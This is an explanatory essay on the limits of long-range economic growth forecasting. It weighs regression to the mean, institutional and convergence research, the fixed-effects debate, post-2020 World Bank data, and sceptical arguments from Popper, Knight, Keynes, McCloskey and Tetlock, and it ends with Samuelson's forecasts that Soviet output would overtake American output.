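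Of the 28 spells of growth above 6 percent, 21 had ended by 2010. Nineteen ended in a slowdown, and two, in South Korea in 1982 and China in 1991, were followed by even faster growth. The typical change was a fall of 4.65 percentage points. Japan's growth fell from 9.0 percent a year to 3.4 percent after 1970, and Gabon's fell from 9.3 percent to -2.7 percent after 1976.

This result comes partly from the method, which ignores small slowdowns. It may never count a boom that fades gently as having ended, and the slowdowns it does count are bound to be large. The figures are a good guide to how bad the end of a boom can be, but they don't reliably show how often booms end that way.

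Pritchett and Summers also estimated that fast growth was a much stronger warning sign of a slowdown than middle income. Many economists had worried about a "middle-income trap", in which countries stop catching up once their wages are too high to compete with poor countries and their technology is not good enough to compete with rich ones. For a country with China's 2011 income and average growth, the estimated chance that a given year would fall at or near the start of a slowdown was 4.5 percent. If the country instead had the most dangerous income, about 20,000 dollars, the chance was 5.7 percent. If it had China's income and China's growth rate, the chance was 14.4 percent.

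They thought China's politics added to the risk. Where courts are weak, investors rely on deals with particular officials, and a change of power can upset many of those deals at once. As evidence, they listed 22 cases in which a country with above-average growth went through a large and rapid move to democracy. Growth was slower afterward in all but one, and the median fall was 3.0 percentage points. Much of that slowdown would probably have happened anyway. Median growth before the transitions was 5.0 percent, and a coefficient of 0.3 would predict a fall of about 2.1 points with no political change.

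China had neither a transition nor a sudden stop between 2013 and 2023. Pritchett and Summers had presented a stop as a risk, not as their main forecast, so this does not refute them. They advised giving a much wider range of outcomes for any country whose growth is far from average. They estimated the standard error of a twenty-year growth forecast at 1.6 percentage points, so a central forecast of 3.9 percent for China had a range of roughly 0.7 to 7.1 percent at two standard errors either way.

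### Do some booms last longer than others?

The average coefficient combines booms and slumps, which may behave differently, so Pritchett and Summers estimated them separately. They left out China and India so that the two booms in question could not influence the results. The coefficient averaged 0.44 for countries with above-average growth and 0.07 for those with below-average growth. This means that slow growers returned almost to average growth within a decade, while fast growers kept nearly half their lead.

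They replied that the most recent data showed no such advantage for booms, and that even 0.44 implied a marked slowdown. With a world average of 2 percent, a coefficient of 0.44 gives growth forecasts of 5.4 percent for China and 3.8 percent for India. Since 2013, China has kept about 0.47 of its lead over that average and India about 0.74. Two countries are too few to establish the size of the coefficient, but their growth fits the figure for booms better than the general figure of 0.3.

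China and India might also be exceptions because of their size. Each has more people than most continents, and a collapse in one province may coincide with a boom in another. Pritchett and Summers tested this too, again excluding both countries, and found that growth persisted less in large economies than in small ones. They pointed to Brazil after 1980 and to Japan, where income per person rose only 12 percent between 1991 and 2011.

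This reply looks weak in hindsight. When they allowed for size, their ten-year growth forecasts fell to 2.8–3.3 percent for China and 3.0–3.7 percent for India, well below actual growth. The test extended a pattern found in much smaller countries to two very large ones, a weakness they acknowledged.

A broader challenge is that the world may have changed since the decades that produced the coefficient. Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian (2021), in *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence*, found that growth in poorer countries has become much steadier. Growth began to vary less from year to year in the 1980s in middle-income countries (by their definition, those with about 8 to 34 percent of American income per person) and in the 1990s in low-income countries. Long collapses also became rarer. In the 1980s, 42 percent of low-income countries had negative average growth over the decade. In both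 the 2000s and the 2010s, only 16 percent did.

Steadier growth should raise the persistence coefficient, because luck then matters less. But the coefficient had not risen by 2010. Between the 1990s and the 2000s it was 0.21, the lowest that Pritchett and Summers found for adjacent decades.

Patel and colleagues also measured persistence directly, as the correlation between a country's growth in one year and the next. It was highest in middle-income countries, which included China by 2011. It had fallen in low-income countries, although the paper's summary describes growth in the developing world as more persistent. They accept Easterly and colleagues' finding that growth persists weakly overall.

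The correlation between one year's growth and the next is of limited use to a long-run forecaster. If a country's growth varied at random around a steady 6 percent, the correlation would be zero, but a forecast of 6 percent for the next thirty years would be excellent. The fall in volatility is better evidence that the old coefficient may now be too low, because a country that avoids collapses can keep more of what it gains in good years.

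### Changes that an average cannot anticipate

East Asia Forum's reply to Pritchett and Summers made a different objection, that their method ignores structural breaks. China's growth took off after the late 1970s because its government allowed private enterprise and reopened the country to foreign trade. China's income per person had grown by 4.3 percent a year from 1968 to 1977. With a coefficient of 0.3, regression to the mean would have forecast growth of 2.7 percent a year for the following years, but actual growth until 1991 was 7.6 percent. Extrapolation would also have given too low a forecast, though by less.

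The reply also argued that in 2014 China was still far enough behind the United States to keep catching up, and predicted that its growth would not settle at 2 to 3 percent any time soon. That has proved correct so far. But it is only limited evidence against Pritchett and Summers, because their main forecast for the first decade was 5 percent and already made some allowance for China's low income.

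Pritchett and Summers explained why they did not go on to forecast growth from its causes. Stable causes, such as geography, cannot explain why growth speeds up and slows down, and causes that do change, such as reforms, are about as hard to forecast as growth itself. To predict China's growth in 1977, a forecaster would have had to know both that China was about to reform and that the reforms would work.

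## The case for relying on causes: do good institutions predict later growth?

Some economists would ask what caused China's growth, and whether that cause still operates, before extending the country's record into the future or averaging it with other countries' records. In their view, thirty years of fast growth from good schools and courts is better evidence of future growth than thirty years of equally fast growth from an oil field that is now running dry.

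### The Lucas critique

The American economist Robert Lucas made the best-known argument for this view in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). He argued that patterns in economic data come from decisions people make under the policies of the time. When a government changes its policy, people change their decisions too, and a pattern that has held for decades can disappear.

One of his examples was the link between inflation and unemployment. Between 1964 and 1969, American inflation rose from 1.3 to 5.5 percent while unemployment fell from 5.2 to 3.5 percent, so it looked as if a government could buy more jobs by accepting higher inflation. But the pattern probably depended on surprise. Prices rose faster than people had expected when they agreed on wages, which made labour cheaper in real terms, and firms hired more. Once workers and firms came to expect inflation, they built it into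 wages and the extra jobs went away. In 1975 inflation was 9.1 percent and unemployment was 8.5 percent. (The oil shock of 1973 also pushed both of them up.)

A country's past growth can stop predicting its future growth in the same way when its government changes the rules that produced that growth, as China's did in the late 1970s. The critique also applies to forecasts based on causes. Suppose economists find that countries with low tariffs grew fast in the 1970s, and most governments then cut their tariffs. The estimated link between tariffs and growth may no longer hold, because it was measured when low tariffs were rare and usually accompanied other good policies.

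### Colonies and the reversal of fortune

Many economists think that institutions, the lasting rules of an economy and a state, are the most important cause of growth. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, made the most influential case for this view using the history of European colonies.

*Reversal of Fortune* (2002) compared former colonies' incomes in 1995 with the share of their people who lived in towns in 1500, which it used as a sign of early prosperity. Colonies that had been richer in 1500 tended to be poorer in 1995. The lands of Mughal India and the Aztec and Inca empires had been richer than the territories that became the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and are now much poorer. A colony whose urban share was 10 percentage points lower in 1500 typically had about twice the income in 1995.

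Geography cannot easily explain a reversal, since the climate and coastline stayed the same. Acemoglu and his co-authors attribute the reversal to institutions. Where Europeans found large, prosperous populations, they took over or set up systems for extracting taxes, labour and minerals. In thinly populated places they settled in large numbers, and demanded secure property and limits on government for themselves. The difference mattered most from the late eighteenth century, when people who could invest safely began to profit from industry.

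Rich countries can afford better courts, so a link between institutions and income does not show which causes which. In *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001), the same economists looked for something that had shaped institutions long ago but had no direct effect on income today. They chose the death rates of European soldiers, sailors and bishops in 64 colonies. Where Europeans died in large numbers, few settled, and the colonisers set up extractive rule that often outlasted independence. The estimates implied that if Nigeria had institutions as good as Chile's, its income could eventually be up to seven times as high.

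The main criticism, made by Glaeser, La Porta and colleagues in *Do Institutions Cause Growth?* (2004), is that settlers brought their schooling and skills as well as their institutions. Low death rates would have encouraged both, so we cannot tell from death rates which of the two made the settler colonies rich. The studies of ancestry over the past five centuries have the same problem. David Albouy also showed in 2012 that the death rates for 36 of the 64 countries came from other countries. Acemoglu and his co-authors replied that their result still holds if they cap the most extreme rates.

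Even if the institutional account is right, it mostly explains why some countries are richer than others, and a forecaster also wants to know how fast they will grow. Its statistical support has also changed over time. *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited* (Pesaran and Smith, 2026) describes work by the economist Robbert Maseland, who traced the estimated effects of 43 "deep" causes of income, such as latitude. Many of the effects grew from about 1960 until about 2000, shortly before the study of colonial origins appeared, and have shrunk since. Pesaran and Smith still find that countries with better protection against expropriation have higher long-run incomes.

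### Growth studies of the 1990s, checked on later data

In the 1990s, economists published many studies that related countries' growth to their starting income and to a long list of characteristics, such as schooling, inflation and political rights. These studies found that poor countries in general were not catching up with rich ones, but that among countries with similar characteristics, the poorer ones grew faster, a pattern called conditional convergence.

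Kremer, Willis and You (2021), in *Converging to Convergence*, used the following 25 years as an out-of-sample test. They found that incomes diverged at 0.5 percent a year in 1985–1995 and converged at 0.7 percent a year in 2005–2015. At these rates, a country with a tenth of another's income typically grew 1.2 percentage points a year more slowly than the richer country in the first period and 1.6 points faster in the second. Even at the 2005–2015 rate, it would need about a century to reach a third of the richer country's income.

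An online tutorial that reruns their data, also called *Converging to Convergence*, ranks countries by income and splits them into quarters.

| Ten years from | Poorest quarter: growth | Second | Third | Richest quarter: growth | Divergence (+) or convergence (−) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 3.5 | +0.5 |
| 1985 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.8 | +0.5 |
| 2000 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 1.3 | −0.7 |
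| 2007 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.3 | −0.8 |

(All figures are in percent a year.)

Growth sped up in poor countries but slowed in rich ones, so part of the convergence benefited no one. The figure for the richest quarter after 2007 also includes the financial crisis. Imam (2026), in *Convergence from Above*, estimated that close to a third of the convergence between 1960 and 2019 came from economies near the top falling back. These were typically countries, such as Japan after the early 1990s, whose incomes had been higher than their investment, population and schooling could support.

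Policies and institutions in poor countries also became more like those of rich countries. Of the 20 characteristics that Kremer and colleagues could compare over time, 17 changed fastest in the countries that were furthest behind. Average tariffs fell from 9.5 to 4.4 percent between 1990 and 2010. About 35 percent of countries had inflation above 15 percent a year between 1972 and 1995, but fewer than 10 percent did after 2000. By contrast, the Center for Global Development argues in a post that poor countries grew faster without radical changes in their institutions.

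Anyone who forecasts from causes needs to know whether the characteristics that predicted growth in the 1990s studies continued to predict it. Kremer and colleagues estimated how much each characteristic predicted growth among countries with the same income, for the decade from 1985 and again for the decade from 2005. They then compared the two sets of estimates by fitting a line through them, which would have a slope of 1 if nothing had changed and 0 if the old estimates had become useless.

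| Characteristics | Slope | R-squared |
|---|---|---|
| Investment, population growth, schooling | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Policies and political institutions | 0.18 | 0.06 |

(Other passages of the paper put the slopes at 0.74 and 0.21, which leaves the contrast intact.)

Freedom House, an American organisation, scores every country on political rights. A country that scored one standard deviation higher in 1985 than another with the same income grew, on average, 0.6 percentage points a year faster over the next decade. From 2005 to 2015, the score predicted almost no difference in growth.

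The stable result in the top row calls for some caution because Kremer and colleagues count only five characteristics in that group, including two labour-force measures. The high R-squared is therefore for a line fitted to about five points. The estimates also shrank a little. One standard deviation more schooling predicted 0.96 points of extra growth a year in the earlier decade and 0.70 points in the later one. Still, these estimates held up far better than those for most policies.

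The weaker link between policy and growth helps to explain why convergence appeared. The relationship is exact when a study allows for one characteristic at a time:

unconditional slope − conditional slope = δ × λ

Each slope on the left shows how growth varies with income, and a negative slope means convergence. δ measures how much more of the characteristic rich countries have, and λ measures how much faster countries grow when they have more of it. In 1985 rich countries had better policies, and countries with better policies grew faster, so the product of δ and λ was large and hid the convergence. By 2005 rich countries still had better policies on most measures, but λ had fallen.

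Kremer and colleagues also controlled for ten characteristics at once in 72 countries. For 1985–1995, this changed the estimate from divergence of 0.42 percent a year to convergence of 0.82 percent. For 2005–2015, it made much less difference, raising estimated convergence from 0.79 to 1.14 percent a year.

Kremer and colleagues offer several explanations for the fall in λ, and a forecaster would draw different lessons from each. One possibility is that only terrible policies do serious harm, so the remaining differences between countries matter less. If so, a return to hyperinflation or closed borders would still be a good reason to forecast slow growth. They found little evidence for this explanation, but could easily have missed it with the data they had.

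Another possibility is that good policies used to be a sign of other, unmeasured strengths, such as capable officials. Many governments have since adopted the policies without those strengths, perhaps partly because they read the growth studies. This would be close to what Lucas warned about, since people would have destroyed the pattern by responding to it.

The old estimates may also have been partly due to luck. Economists in the 1990s had about a hundred countries and dozens of characteristics to try, and they paid most attention to the characteristics with large effects. Estimates selected for being large regress to the mean in later data, just as exceptional growth rates do.

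### The dispute over country fixed effects

Acemoglu rejected the idea that institutions matter less than they used to. In *Comment*, Acemoglu and Molina (2022) reanalysed the data and argued that Kremer and colleagues had left out essential country fixed effects.

A country fixed effect is a separate constant for each country in the statistical model. It accounts for all the lasting factors that make the country richer or poorer than others, including unmeasured ones. With fixed effects, economists compare each country with its own usual level. They ask whether Ghana grows faster when it is poorer than usual, rather than whether it grows faster than Norway.

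Leaving them out can mislead. Suppose a rich country's normal income is 50,000 dollars and a poor country's is 5,000. Both normal levels rise by 2 percent a year, and each country closes a tenth of any gap between its actual and normal income every year.

If both countries are at their normal levels, both grow by 2 percent, so an economist who looks only at income and growth will find no convergence. Yet both would recover quickly from a shock. Now suppose a war pushes the poor country's income 20 percent below normal. As it recovers, it grows about 2 percentage points faster than the rich country at first, and the same economist will find convergence. Neither economy works differently, and the bias has changed only because the poor country fell below its normal level.

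The bias can be very large. In an example by Pesaran and Smith, countries actually close 20 percent of the gap to their own normal income each year, but the usual comparison across countries gives an estimate of about 1 percent.

Acemoglu and Molina estimated a separate convergence rate for each country, using 46 years of data on average. More than 88 percent of countries showed convergence, while a single estimate for all countries without fixed effects was practically zero. When they repeated the analysis by decade, the countries' own rates hardly changed, and the whole shift towards convergence came from bias in the estimate without fixed effects.

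The 88 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because this kind of estimate tends to show a return to normal even where there is none. If a country's income moved at random relative to the world trend, with no normal level to return to, an estimate from a record this long would still show convergence about 95 percent of the time. But the argument about bias doesn't depend on the figure.

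Kremer and colleagues accept that fixed effects produce strong convergence in every period, at 10 percent a year or more. They reply that each country is then converging to its own normal income, while they want to know whether those normal incomes are getting closer together. Fixed effects remove the differences between normal incomes. When they let the fixed effects change from decade to decade, the spread between countries' effects narrowed after 1990, as their main result would suggest.

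Kremer and colleagues had at first made a stronger claim, that the fixed effects were not very stable over time and so were of doubtful use. They withdrew it after Acemoglu and Molina found correlations above 0.95 between decades. They also conceded that fixed effects may make sense for estimating how institutions affect growth, the part of the dispute that matters most to someone forecasting from causes.

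### Does democracy still raise growth?

Acemoglu and Molina compared countries before and after they became democratic, using fixed effects and controlling for income in the previous four years. This control matters because countries often become democratic during a slump, and some of their later growth is just recovery. They estimate that a lasting move to democracy raises income per person by about 20 percent after 25 years.

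They then let the effect change over time and found no sign that it had weakened. The estimated effect grew under all four of their methods, but none of the increases was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. They also found that the decline reported by Kremer and colleagues depends on the choice of years. With ten-year growth rates, the link between democracy and growth rises and falls instead of fading steadily, and with annual growth there is no decline.

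The West African neighbours Benin and Togo fit this account. *Difference-in-differences with as few as two cross-sectional units* (2024) compares them from 1960 to 2018. Neither was consistently richer before 1990, when Benin began to democratise, but Benin has since moved clearly ahead. One pair of countries cannot show that democracy was the reason.

The slowdowns that Pritchett and Summers found after moves to democracy are only weak evidence against a benefit, since much of the slowing would probably have happened anyway. Pesaran and Smith raise a more serious objection. Fixed effects allow countries to have different normal incomes but assume that all those incomes grow at the same rate in the long run. If some countries are better at adopting new technology, and those countries also tend to become democratic, the estimated effect of democracy will include growth that would have happened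 without it. When Pesaran and Smith allowed for different trends in 148 countries, the estimate shrank and was no longer statistically significant. The 20 percent figure therefore depends on an assumption that may be false. Democracy could still have an effect, because a model with so many separate trends leaves less information for estimating anything else.

### What the two readings imply for a forecast

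On Kremer and colleagues' reading, a forecaster should expect an autocracy with a tenth of American income to catch up, though slowly, because it is poor, should pay attention to its schooling and investment, and should give very little weight to its political rights score. At the 2005–2015 rate of catch-up, it would have about 14.5 percent of American income after 25 years.

In Acemoglu and Molina's view, a country's poverty is no reason to expect it to catch up, because it may already be at its normal income level. If a country with about a tenth of American income is at its normal level and its institutions don't change, it will still have about a tenth in 25 years. If it becomes a democracy at the start of that period, it will have about 12 percent. Democracy would then add 0.7 percentage points to annual growth, which is small compared with the roughly 2 points by which a country's annual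 growth over a decade typically differs from the average.

To use this second approach, a forecaster also has to predict which countries will become and stay democratic. That is difficult. Kremer and colleagues report that in every decade since 1980, roughly 10 percent of countries have become less democratic.

The technical argument over bias matters less to a forecaster than to someone advising a government, who needs a causal estimate to judge what a reform would do. A forecaster can use the fact that poor countries have been growing faster, whatever the reason, but only while the pattern lasts. Acemoglu and Molina's analysis implies that it may not last, since a pattern that depends on how far countries are from their normal incomes can change without any change in how economies work. Kremer and colleagues also warn against projecting the trend. They had found convergence over only about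 twenty years, after centuries of divergence.

### Convergence since 2020

For most groups of poor countries, convergence has stopped. The World Bank's *Global recovery* (2026) estimates that the gap in income per person between low-income countries and advanced economies widened by 10 percent from 2019 to 2025. In countries affected by conflict or very weak government, it widened by almost 15 percent. Between 2008 and 2014, after the financial crisis, the same gaps had narrowed by about 3 and 7 percent, respectively. More than 40 percent of low-income countries had lower income per person in 2025 than in 2019.

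The World Bank (2026) expects that by 2028 developing economies will together have gone nearly a decade without gaining on the advanced ones, if China and India, the main exceptions, are left out. This is partly a forecast, made in June 2026 during an energy crisis that followed the closure of the Strait of Hormuz.

These figures measure something slightly different from what Kremer and colleagues measured. The World Bank's *Highlights from Chapter 1* (2026) adds up the output of groups of countries at market exchange rates, so a few large economies can dominate the result. Kremer and colleagues gave every country equal weight and adjusted for differences in prices. The picture is more mixed if we simply count countries. Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, writes in a foreword summarised in the bank's *Navigating a Cloudy Outlook* that virtually half of developing economies have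 failed to narrow the gap since 2019.

Even so, convergence has not sped up as a simple extrapolation would have implied. In Kremer and colleagues' data, the rate of convergence rose by about 0.025 percentage points a year. Extended to 2020, that trend gives convergence of about 1 percent a year for the following decade, faster than in any period they studied. Halfway through the decade, the World Bank's figures show nothing close to that rate.

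The World Bank attributes part of the setback to government budgets. Developing countries entered the pandemic with much larger deficits and debts than they had before the financial crisis, so they could afford less support for their economies, while advanced economies spent heavily. War and weak trade growth made the recovery harder. Even a forecaster in 2015 who perfectly understood how institutions affect growth would have needed to foresee the pandemic and how much debt each government would have when it began.

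## The case that long-range social forecasts cannot be made

Sceptics think surprises like the pandemic are so common, and matter so much, that no method can forecast a society decades ahead. The philosopher Karl Popper went further than most and claimed to have proved this by logic.

### Popper's argument

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper attacked the belief that history follows laws from which we can predict its later stages. He called this belief historicism. One of his examples was Marx's theory that capitalism must give way to socialism. Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out the argument from Popper's preface, which runs roughly as follows:

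1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. Rational or scientific methods cannot tell us how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. We therefore cannot predict the future course of history.
4. It follows that no scientific theory of historical development can serve as a basis for prediction.
5. Historicism therefore aims at something impossible.

Few people would dispute that knowledge shapes history. *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) gives the example of Malthus, the English economist who expected population growth to end in mass starvation. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about growing food and limiting births.

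Popper defended the claim about future knowledge by saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". For example, if someone in 1957 had fully understood how the internet would work, that understanding would have been part of the knowledge of 1957. Popper admitted that his remark was not a proof, but he later published a formal argument that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

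Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's claim that we cannot know future knowledge is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means whatever we do not yet know, the claim doesn't establish that there will be any. Similarly, a professor could tell students that they cannot know the answers to the questions they cannot answer, but they might still get every question right. The article agrees that big discoveries will probably continue to surprise us, because they always have. But that is an argument from experience, so Popper's case, much like a trend forecast, relies on a past pattern continuing.

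People can also foresee a discovery in outline. Some predicted television at the start of the twentieth century without knowing how to build one.

Popper accepted that economists can test theories by predicting what will happen under stated conditions. He said he had ruled out predicting history only to the extent that new knowledge influences it. Long-run economic growth depends heavily on new knowledge, so growth forecasters need a better answer to his argument than this exception.

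### Forecasting a total without its parts

An outcome can depend on unpredictable events and still be fairly predictable. A life insurer doesn't know which customers will die next year, but can estimate how many will. Similarly, the trend forecast for Denmark from 1916 came close without anyone having to foresee the computer.

Suppose that a hundred inventions in a decade each add 0.2 percent to a country's income on average. Nobody knows what they will be, and the effect of any one is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. Ignoring compounding, together they add about 20 percent over the decade, or 2 percent a year. If their effects are independent, the standard deviation of the total is only √100 × 0.2 = 2 percentage points. A forecaster could then expect growth of between 1.6 and 2.4 percent a year, which is within two standard deviations of the average.

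This works much less well if inventions depend on one another, as many depended on electricity. With a correlation of 0.1 between their effects, the standard deviation of the total rises from 2 to 6.6 points, and the range widens to between 0.7 and 3.3 percent a year.

Popper could also reply that the number and size of future inventions are themselves part of future knowledge. The example does assume that both will stay about the same on average. Logic cannot settle whether they will, so we have to look at evidence. The best evidence that they can stay steady is the long record of roughly 2 percent growth in the United States.

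### Laws and trends

Popper's distinction between laws and trends is more useful to forecasters than his logical argument. A law describes what always happens under certain conditions, while a trend describes what has happened in one place over one period. In a passage reprinted in Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism*, Popper explains the difference with a thread that can carry one pound. The law is that such a thread breaks under any heavier weight, but to predict that this particular thread will break, we also need to know that someone has hung two pounds on it.

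Trends depend on conditions, and they may stop when the conditions change. Popper's example was the trend Marx described towards an ever larger stock of machines and other means of production. Popper wrote that we should hardly expect it to continue if the population were falling rapidly. He thought historicists went wrong because they could not imagine the conditions under which their favourite trend would disappear.

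Some trends even use up the conditions they need, as catch-up growth does.

Historicists often compared their forecasts to astronomers' predictions of eclipses. Popper replied that astronomers can predict eclipses far ahead only because the solar system is "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, he thought science mostly makes conditional predictions, of the form "if X happens, Y will follow". An unconditional prediction also requires knowing that X will happen.

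Many economists see their work as predicting what would happen under given conditions. John Cochrane, in Cato Unbound's *In Defense of the Hedgehogs* (2011), wrote that economics is mainly about questions such as how much a trillion-dollar stimulus would add to output. But conditional answers are not enough for someone planning a pension, who needs to know what will happen.

A forecaster can turn a conditional forecast into an unconditional one by assigning probabilities to the conditions. Suppose that a country has an 80 percent chance of growing by more than 4 percent a year if its export markets stay open, and a 20 percent chance if they close. If there is a 70 percent chance that they stay open, the overall chance of fast growth is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 62 percent. Popper's distinction between laws and trends does not rule out such a forecast, but it is difficult to find a basis for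 the 70 percent figure.

### Uncertainty without probabilities

Knight (1921) argued in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* that many important events have no measurable probability. He used "risk" for uncertainty that we can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind we cannot. We can calculate the odds of a dice throw, and an insurer can work out the chance of a fire from records of similar buildings. But a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory faces a situation so unusual that, in Knight's view, there are too few similar cases from which to calculate the odds.

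Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, argued that some things cannot be forecast over long horizons, such as the price of copper and the rate of interest twenty years ahead. "We simply do not know", he wrote. He thought people cope partly by treating the present as a better guide to the future than past experience justifies. On this view, extending a trend is often just a convention that lets people get on with business.

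Neither argument rules out all long-range forecasts. Keynes called life expectancy "only slightly uncertain". Knight conceded that his categories differ only in degree, since nothing is completely unique and we can always find a loosely similar group of cases. He also noted that we can judge a person's estimates by how well they have judged other situations. Calibration scores measure that record numerically, even if every event is different.

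Scores help much less with twenty-year forecasts, because few forecasters live long enough to build up a record. Success at one-year forecasts may not carry over to twenty-year ones. Knight and Keynes therefore give good reasons to use wide ranges and to distrust exact probabilities, especially for prices.

### Small causes with large effects

Tetlock and colleagues report that some sceptics consider long-range forecasting impossible because small differences at the start can change everything later, and because early accidents can commit a society to one path. The first reason comes from the study of weather, where tiny errors in a computer model's starting data ruin a forecast within weeks.

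Better data do not help much. If an error doubles every two days, an error of one part in a thousand will be as large as the quantity itself after about twenty days. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more accurately would delay this by only about another twenty days.

But this limit applies to forecasts of details. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Copenhagen on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Some economic totals are similarly stable. American income was stable in this way after the Depression, but Brazilian income was not after 1980. To use the weather argument against a growth forecast, a sceptic would need to show that small disturbances to growth build up instead of fading.

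### Forecasts that change behaviour

An economic forecast can change what it predicts because people can read it and act on it, whereas a weather forecast doesn't change the weather. McDonough argues that Marx may have undermined his own prediction of revolution in this way, since employers could read his account of capitalism's weaknesses and make changes to prevent one. The mechanism is plausible, but that doesn't establish that employers' reading of Marx prevented a revolution.

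A forecaster who knows how people will react can sometimes allow for their reaction. Suppose that unemployment will reach 10 percent if nobody publishes a forecast, and that the government will cut it by half a point for every point in a published forecast. A forecast of 10 percent will be wrong, because unemployment will be 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 5 percent. But a forecast of 6.7 percent will be right, because 10 − 0.5 × 6.7 is also about 6.7.

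Nobody knows precisely how people will react to a forecast over thirty years. The problem is worst for forecasts that powerful people believe and can act on, such as forecasts of a revolution or a debt crisis. Few people are likely to change their plans because of a forecast that income in Denmark will grow by 1.9 percent a year.

Marxists had another way to protect their predictions. In *Philosophy and Ideology*, Jordan (1963) reports that the Bolshevik leader Nikolai Bukharin claimed to know the direction of social change but not its timing.

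### If the forecast is so good, why is the forecaster not rich?

The economist Deirdre McCloskey, in *Voodoo Economics* (1991), uses economics to argue against economic forecasts. Anyone who could predict the price of corn better than the traders in Chicago could buy and sell corn for future delivery at a profit. With borrowed money, 500 dollars would soon become 500 million. Agricultural economists who discuss next month's corn price on the radio are not that rich, so McCloskey concludes that they don't know more than the market.

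She also tells of a group of well-known economists at Stanford and Chicago who were sure in the early 1970s that interest rates, then as high as 7.5 percent, had to fall. Their bankers refused to lend them money to bet on it. Rates rose, and the group lost heavily on bonds.

This is a strong argument against anyone who sells tips on next month's prices. It is weaker against long-range forecasts of income, for three reasons. The market price of corn for future delivery already reflects what traders expect, so it may be a useful forecast even if nobody can beat it. A reliable public forecast may earn nobody a profit because everyone already uses it. And no large market trades a country's income per person in 2050.

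Even where there is a market, long horizons make it hard to profit from being right. A trader who correctly predicts that a share will be worth 20 percent more in thirty years than the market expects will gain only about an extra 0.6 percent a year by buying it now. That is little reward for such a long wait, so mistakes in long-range expectations could easily persist.

In a passage from a 1994 book quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2013), McCloskey accepts that economists can make broad, conditional predictions, but says that no such prediction is a way to get rich.

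### The moderate reply

Tetlock and colleagues call the two main positions radical scepticism and moderate meliorism. Radical sceptics expect forecasting to become hopeless quickly as the time horizon lengthens. Meliorists agree that predictability usually falls with time, but think it falls much faster for some variables than for others. They expect that knowledgeable people can forecast some topics decades ahead, but that nobody can do so for others.

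It is far-fetched that anyone could name the American president 25 years in advance. National borders, the spread of nuclear weapons and countries' rankings by income or life expectancy change more slowly than who holds that office. Meliorists compare forecasting them to how an engineer assesses a house on a hill. The engineer cannot say when the house will slide, but can estimate how the risk increases with the slope and the type of soil. Meliorists concede that an unexpected shock can defeat even the best forecasters, and that experts tend to follow fashion and promote themselves.

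Economic data fit this view well. The correlation between countries' incomes in 1960 and 1988 was 0.92. If it kept falling at the same rate, it would take about 230 years to fall to 0.5. For growth rates, the correlation from one decade to the next is 0.3, which implies that it would fall to 0.5 in less than six years. These figures are rough, since the rate of decline may not be constant, but the difference is very large.

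The sceptical view would be hard to defend if informed forecasters repeatedly beat the base rate over 25 years, on questions fixed in advance and in several separate periods. One such test, by Tetlock and colleagues, partly supported each side, because specialists beat generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on changes to borders. Sceptics could still answer any success by saying that 25 years is not long-range, so their claim is testable only if they name a horizon before the results are in.

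Meliorists can also protect their view by searching for successes afterwards. If researchers test forecasts on 40 topics and the forecasters have no skill, about two topics will still pass a test at the 5 percent level by luck. The meliorist view would be weakened if skill on a topic in one period regularly disappeared in the next, or if forecasts of slow-moving variables became useless as quickly as forecasts of other variables.

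Some sceptics claim only that experts cannot beat a simple rule such as the base rate. But if that rule gives good results over decades, long-range forecasting is possible, and anyone can do it.

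## Forecasts that one economic system would overtake another

Some of the best-known long-range forecasts name the year in which one country's economy will pass another's. Unlike most claims about the distant future, they are specific enough to be proved wrong. Politicians and journalists have also treated them as judgments of whole systems: first Soviet planning, then Japanese management, and now China's mix of markets and party rule.

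### The arithmetic of overtaking

If two economies keep growing at constant rates, the date depends on how far apart they are and how much faster the poorer one grows:

years to overtake = ln(leader's income ÷ follower's income) ÷ gap in growth rates

The formula uses the natural logarithm (ln) because growth compounds, and it works for both total output and income per person. When the leader has twice the follower's income, ln 2 is 0.693, so the follower needs 23 years to catch up if it grows 3 percentage points a year faster, 35 years at 2 points and 69 years at 1 point.

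Small errors in the estimated difference between growth rates can move the forecast catch-up date by decades. Errors in the starting income ratio usually matter less. If the follower grows 2 percentage points faster and the leader has 2.2 times the follower's income instead of 2 times, catching up takes 39 years instead of 35.

Forecasters rarely know the gap in growth rates to within a percentage point. Pritchett and Summers' margin for a twenty-year forecast is 3.2 points either way, so a forecast gap of 2 points could turn out to be anything from −1.2 to 5.2, even if we know exactly how fast the leader will grow. The follower might catch up in 13 years if the gap is at the top of that range, or never if it is zero or negative.

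### The Soviet Union in American textbooks

Paul Samuelson's *Economics* introduced millions of American students to the subject. The 1961 edition had a chart projecting American and Soviet output from 1960 to 2000, which Cafe Hayek's *Growing Fast and Getting Nowhere* (2006) describes. In the chart, American output started at twice the Soviet level but grew more slowly. According to Marginal Revolution's *Soviet Growth & American Textbooks*, the textbook forecast that Soviet output would overtake American output as early as 1984 or as late as 1997. For that to happen, Soviet output would have to grow faster than American output by 2.9 percentage points a year for the earlier date, or 1.9 for the later one.

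Later editions repeated the analysis with later dates, which by 1980 were 2002 and 2012. The earlier of the two dates was 23 years away in 1961 and still 22 years away in 1980. Samuelson did not acknowledge the previous misses and offered little explanation beyond bad weather in the Soviet Union.

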